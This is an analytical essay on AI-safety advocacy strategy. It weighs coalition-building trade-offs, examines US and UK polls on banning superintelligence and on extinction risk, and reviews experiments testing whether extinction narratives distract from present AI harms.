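Even if familiar harms attract more people, the resulting movement might not ask for a law on superintelligence. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, worries that a movement trying to address everyone's concerns will end up dropping extinction risk. Transformer reports his view that the demands most likely to rally a crowd, such as a moratorium on data centres, don't necessarily make good policy. He thinks the AI safety community's main assets are expert credibility and broad, vague public support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could ruin both.

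Suppose a coalition has 100,000 active members, of whom 40,000 joined because of jobs, 30,000 because of children, 20,000 because of data centres and 10,000 because of extinction. Congress offers a bill that retrains workers and makes chatbots safer for children, but doesn't regulate frontier models. The bill satisfies 70,000 members, who may well stop campaigning. If the leaders reject it, most of their members will wonder why.

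McCoy answers that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and the groups that take part will decide what the laws contain. If people campaigning on extinction stay away, he says, legislators will leave their concerns out. In the example, 10,000 people acting alone might not get extinction into the bill either. Leicht's objection is therefore strongest if those 10,000 could achieve something alone, through experts and private briefings as ControlAI tries to do. Leicht acknowledges that this approach has drawbacks too. He sees a huge gap in understanding between insiders and everyone else, and told Transformer, "I don't have a solution to it."

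A coalition can reduce the danger by agreeing in advance which demands it won't trade away. The Pro-Human AI Declaration includes both a principle against racing to superintelligence and protections for people, so members have at least endorsed both. Campaigners can also recruit widely without adding demands. The Statement on Superintelligence contains a single demand, and Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* lists the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and the former Irish president Mary Robinson among its backers. This approach avoids the problem Leicht raises, though signing a statement online takes far less effort than the organising McCoy has in mind.

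### What the polls asked

Advocates of a ban most naturally cite a poll that the Future of Life Institute paid for. Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults for it between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or nobody should ever develop it. That total includes the 30% of respondents who said "never". Only 5% wanted companies to develop it as quickly as possible.

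In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), respondents first read a description of superhuman AI as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". They also read that many researchers think such systems might follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, and that supporters expect enormous benefits while critics warn of extreme risks. The summary is reasonably balanced, but most voters don't read one before deciding how to vote.

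Two other results suggest that respondents agreed easily with whatever they were asked about:

- 66% called the potential extinction of humanity a good reason not to build superhuman AI. The five other risks on the list scored between 61% and 66%, so extinction barely stood out. Meanwhile 67% called solving major scientific challenges a good reason to build it.
- About 73% supported regulating advanced AI like pharmaceuticals, with extensive testing before release. "Regulation like software" was the third most popular approach, ahead of the immediate pause that 64% supported. At least a third of respondents must therefore have supported treating AI both like medicine and like software, which usually goes on sale without anyone's approval.

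Other polls have also found majorities for strict rules. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely American voters on 10 and 11 June, in which 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Such high support is unsurprising, since few people are likely to want machines that nobody can switch off.

Universities with no campaign to promote have also run polls. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that American adults were more concerned than excited about AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March, according to ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse*. Asked whether the government had done too much or too little to regulate AI, 65% said "too little" and 8% said "too much", The Brighter Side of News' *Americans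 are increasingly concerned about AI* reports. Even among Republicans, 53% said "too little". These results are strong evidence that Americans want more regulation of AI, but the questions didn't cover a ban on superintelligence.

Extinction itself gets very different results depending on the question:

| Question | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do you agree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority? | 1,001 US voters, July 2023 | 70% agreed |
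| The same question | 273 Harvard undergraduates, 2024 | About 40% agreed |
| Are you worried that AI will threaten humanity's future? | US adults, April 2025 | 56% were worried |
| Are you concerned that AI could end the human race? | US adults, March 2025 | 37% were concerned |
| What are the three likeliest causes of human extinction in the next 100 years? | 1,452 British adults, 2024 | About 9% named AI |

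The first two rows come from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) and the third from the Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*. The Future of Life Institute cites the fourth, a YouGov poll. Rethink Priorities (2024) asked the last question and had respondents write their own answers, so nothing prompted them to think of AI. Climate change came first, with 58%. The samples differ too much for exact comparison, but far more people acknowledge the danger when asked about it than bring it up themselves.

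### Why a ban can be popular when extinction ranks last

These results are compatible. Suppose a voter rates her worry about AI taking jobs at 9 out of 10, about children's chatbots at 8 and about extinction at 7. She tells one pollster that companies shouldn't build superintelligence until it is safe. Another pollster asks her to choose the most and least compelling of three messages, and she chooses extinction as the least compelling. If every voter were like her, they would all support a ban, and extinction would still rank last.

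She might also support a ban without believing in the risk of extinction. Respondents in the Future of Life Institute's poll were almost as worried about the concentration of power and about AI replacing human decisions, and either is reason enough to oppose superintelligence. People may also mean different things by "safe". Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) asked Americans to explain in their own words why they considered AI unsafe, and inaccurate information was among the main reasons. Someone who wants AI to be "proven safe" may be thinking partly of chatbots that give wrong answers, although the institute's poll described something much more powerful.

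People can also support a ban in a survey without spending an evening at a public meeting or voting for a candidate they otherwise dislike. Politicians care about an issue's *salience*, how important people consider it compared with other issues, because it affects whom people vote for. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) surveyed more than 10,000 people in the United States and four European countries in June 2025. Respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. When asked about AI in particular, 60% worried about its effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs.

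AI may have become a bigger public concern since Seismic's survey. GZERO Media (2026) describes a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the British research firm Public First, which is unrelated to the American political group Public First Action. Just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. The two surveys covered different countries and asked different questions, so comparing them can at most suggest a trend. Respondents who chose "AI development" could also have had jobs in mind as easily as extinction.

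Voting to ban superintelligence probably wouldn't make a senator unpopular, but few voters would reward it or punish a vote against it, so the industry's money and the president's views can easily matter more than voters' opinions. This supports Alfour's decision to approach politicians directly, since the public isn't yet pressing them, and McCoy's view that somebody has to organise the public before a costly law can pass.

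### Whether warnings of extinction distract from present harms

Critics who would address present harms first often argue that talk of extinction makes people care less about those harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with about 10,800 people in 2024. Two experiments were run in the United States, and the third was split between the United States and Britain.

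Participants were assigned to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing different harms, how likely those harms were in the next ten years, and how serious they would be.

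The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. If they had also distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen below the control group's. The main results were:

| Rating | Study and scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Statistically clear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
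| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Study 2, 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | Study 2, 1–10 | −0.42 | Borderline |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The last column corrects for the number of hypotheses. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 in advance, and with that many tests a few will look significant by chance. The only sign of distraction was the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which just missed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance after this correction (P = 0.051). It didn't recur in Study 3, where the published figures imply that a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely.

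Participants in every group also rated existential harms as less likely than immediate ones, but about equally serious if they happened. Extinction does badly in message tests partly because many people don't expect it to happen.

The experiments are good evidence against the claim that a few alarming headlines make ordinary readers stop caring about bias or misinformation. They are much weaker evidence about newspapers, research funders and legislatures. A participant can rate both dangers highly, but a committee with time for only one hearing has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the findings leave open how institutions set their agendas and spend their money. Hoes was more careful than the article's title when she told the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present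 problems.

Participants also read the headlines only once, so the experiments can't show what years of campaigning would do. Leicht fears the opposite effect, that people who join a movement over jobs or children will lose interest in superintelligence once those concerns are addressed, but the main analysis didn't cover this. Researchers could test it by recruiting people through one issue, telling them that Congress had dealt with it, and then asking them to call their senator about the other.
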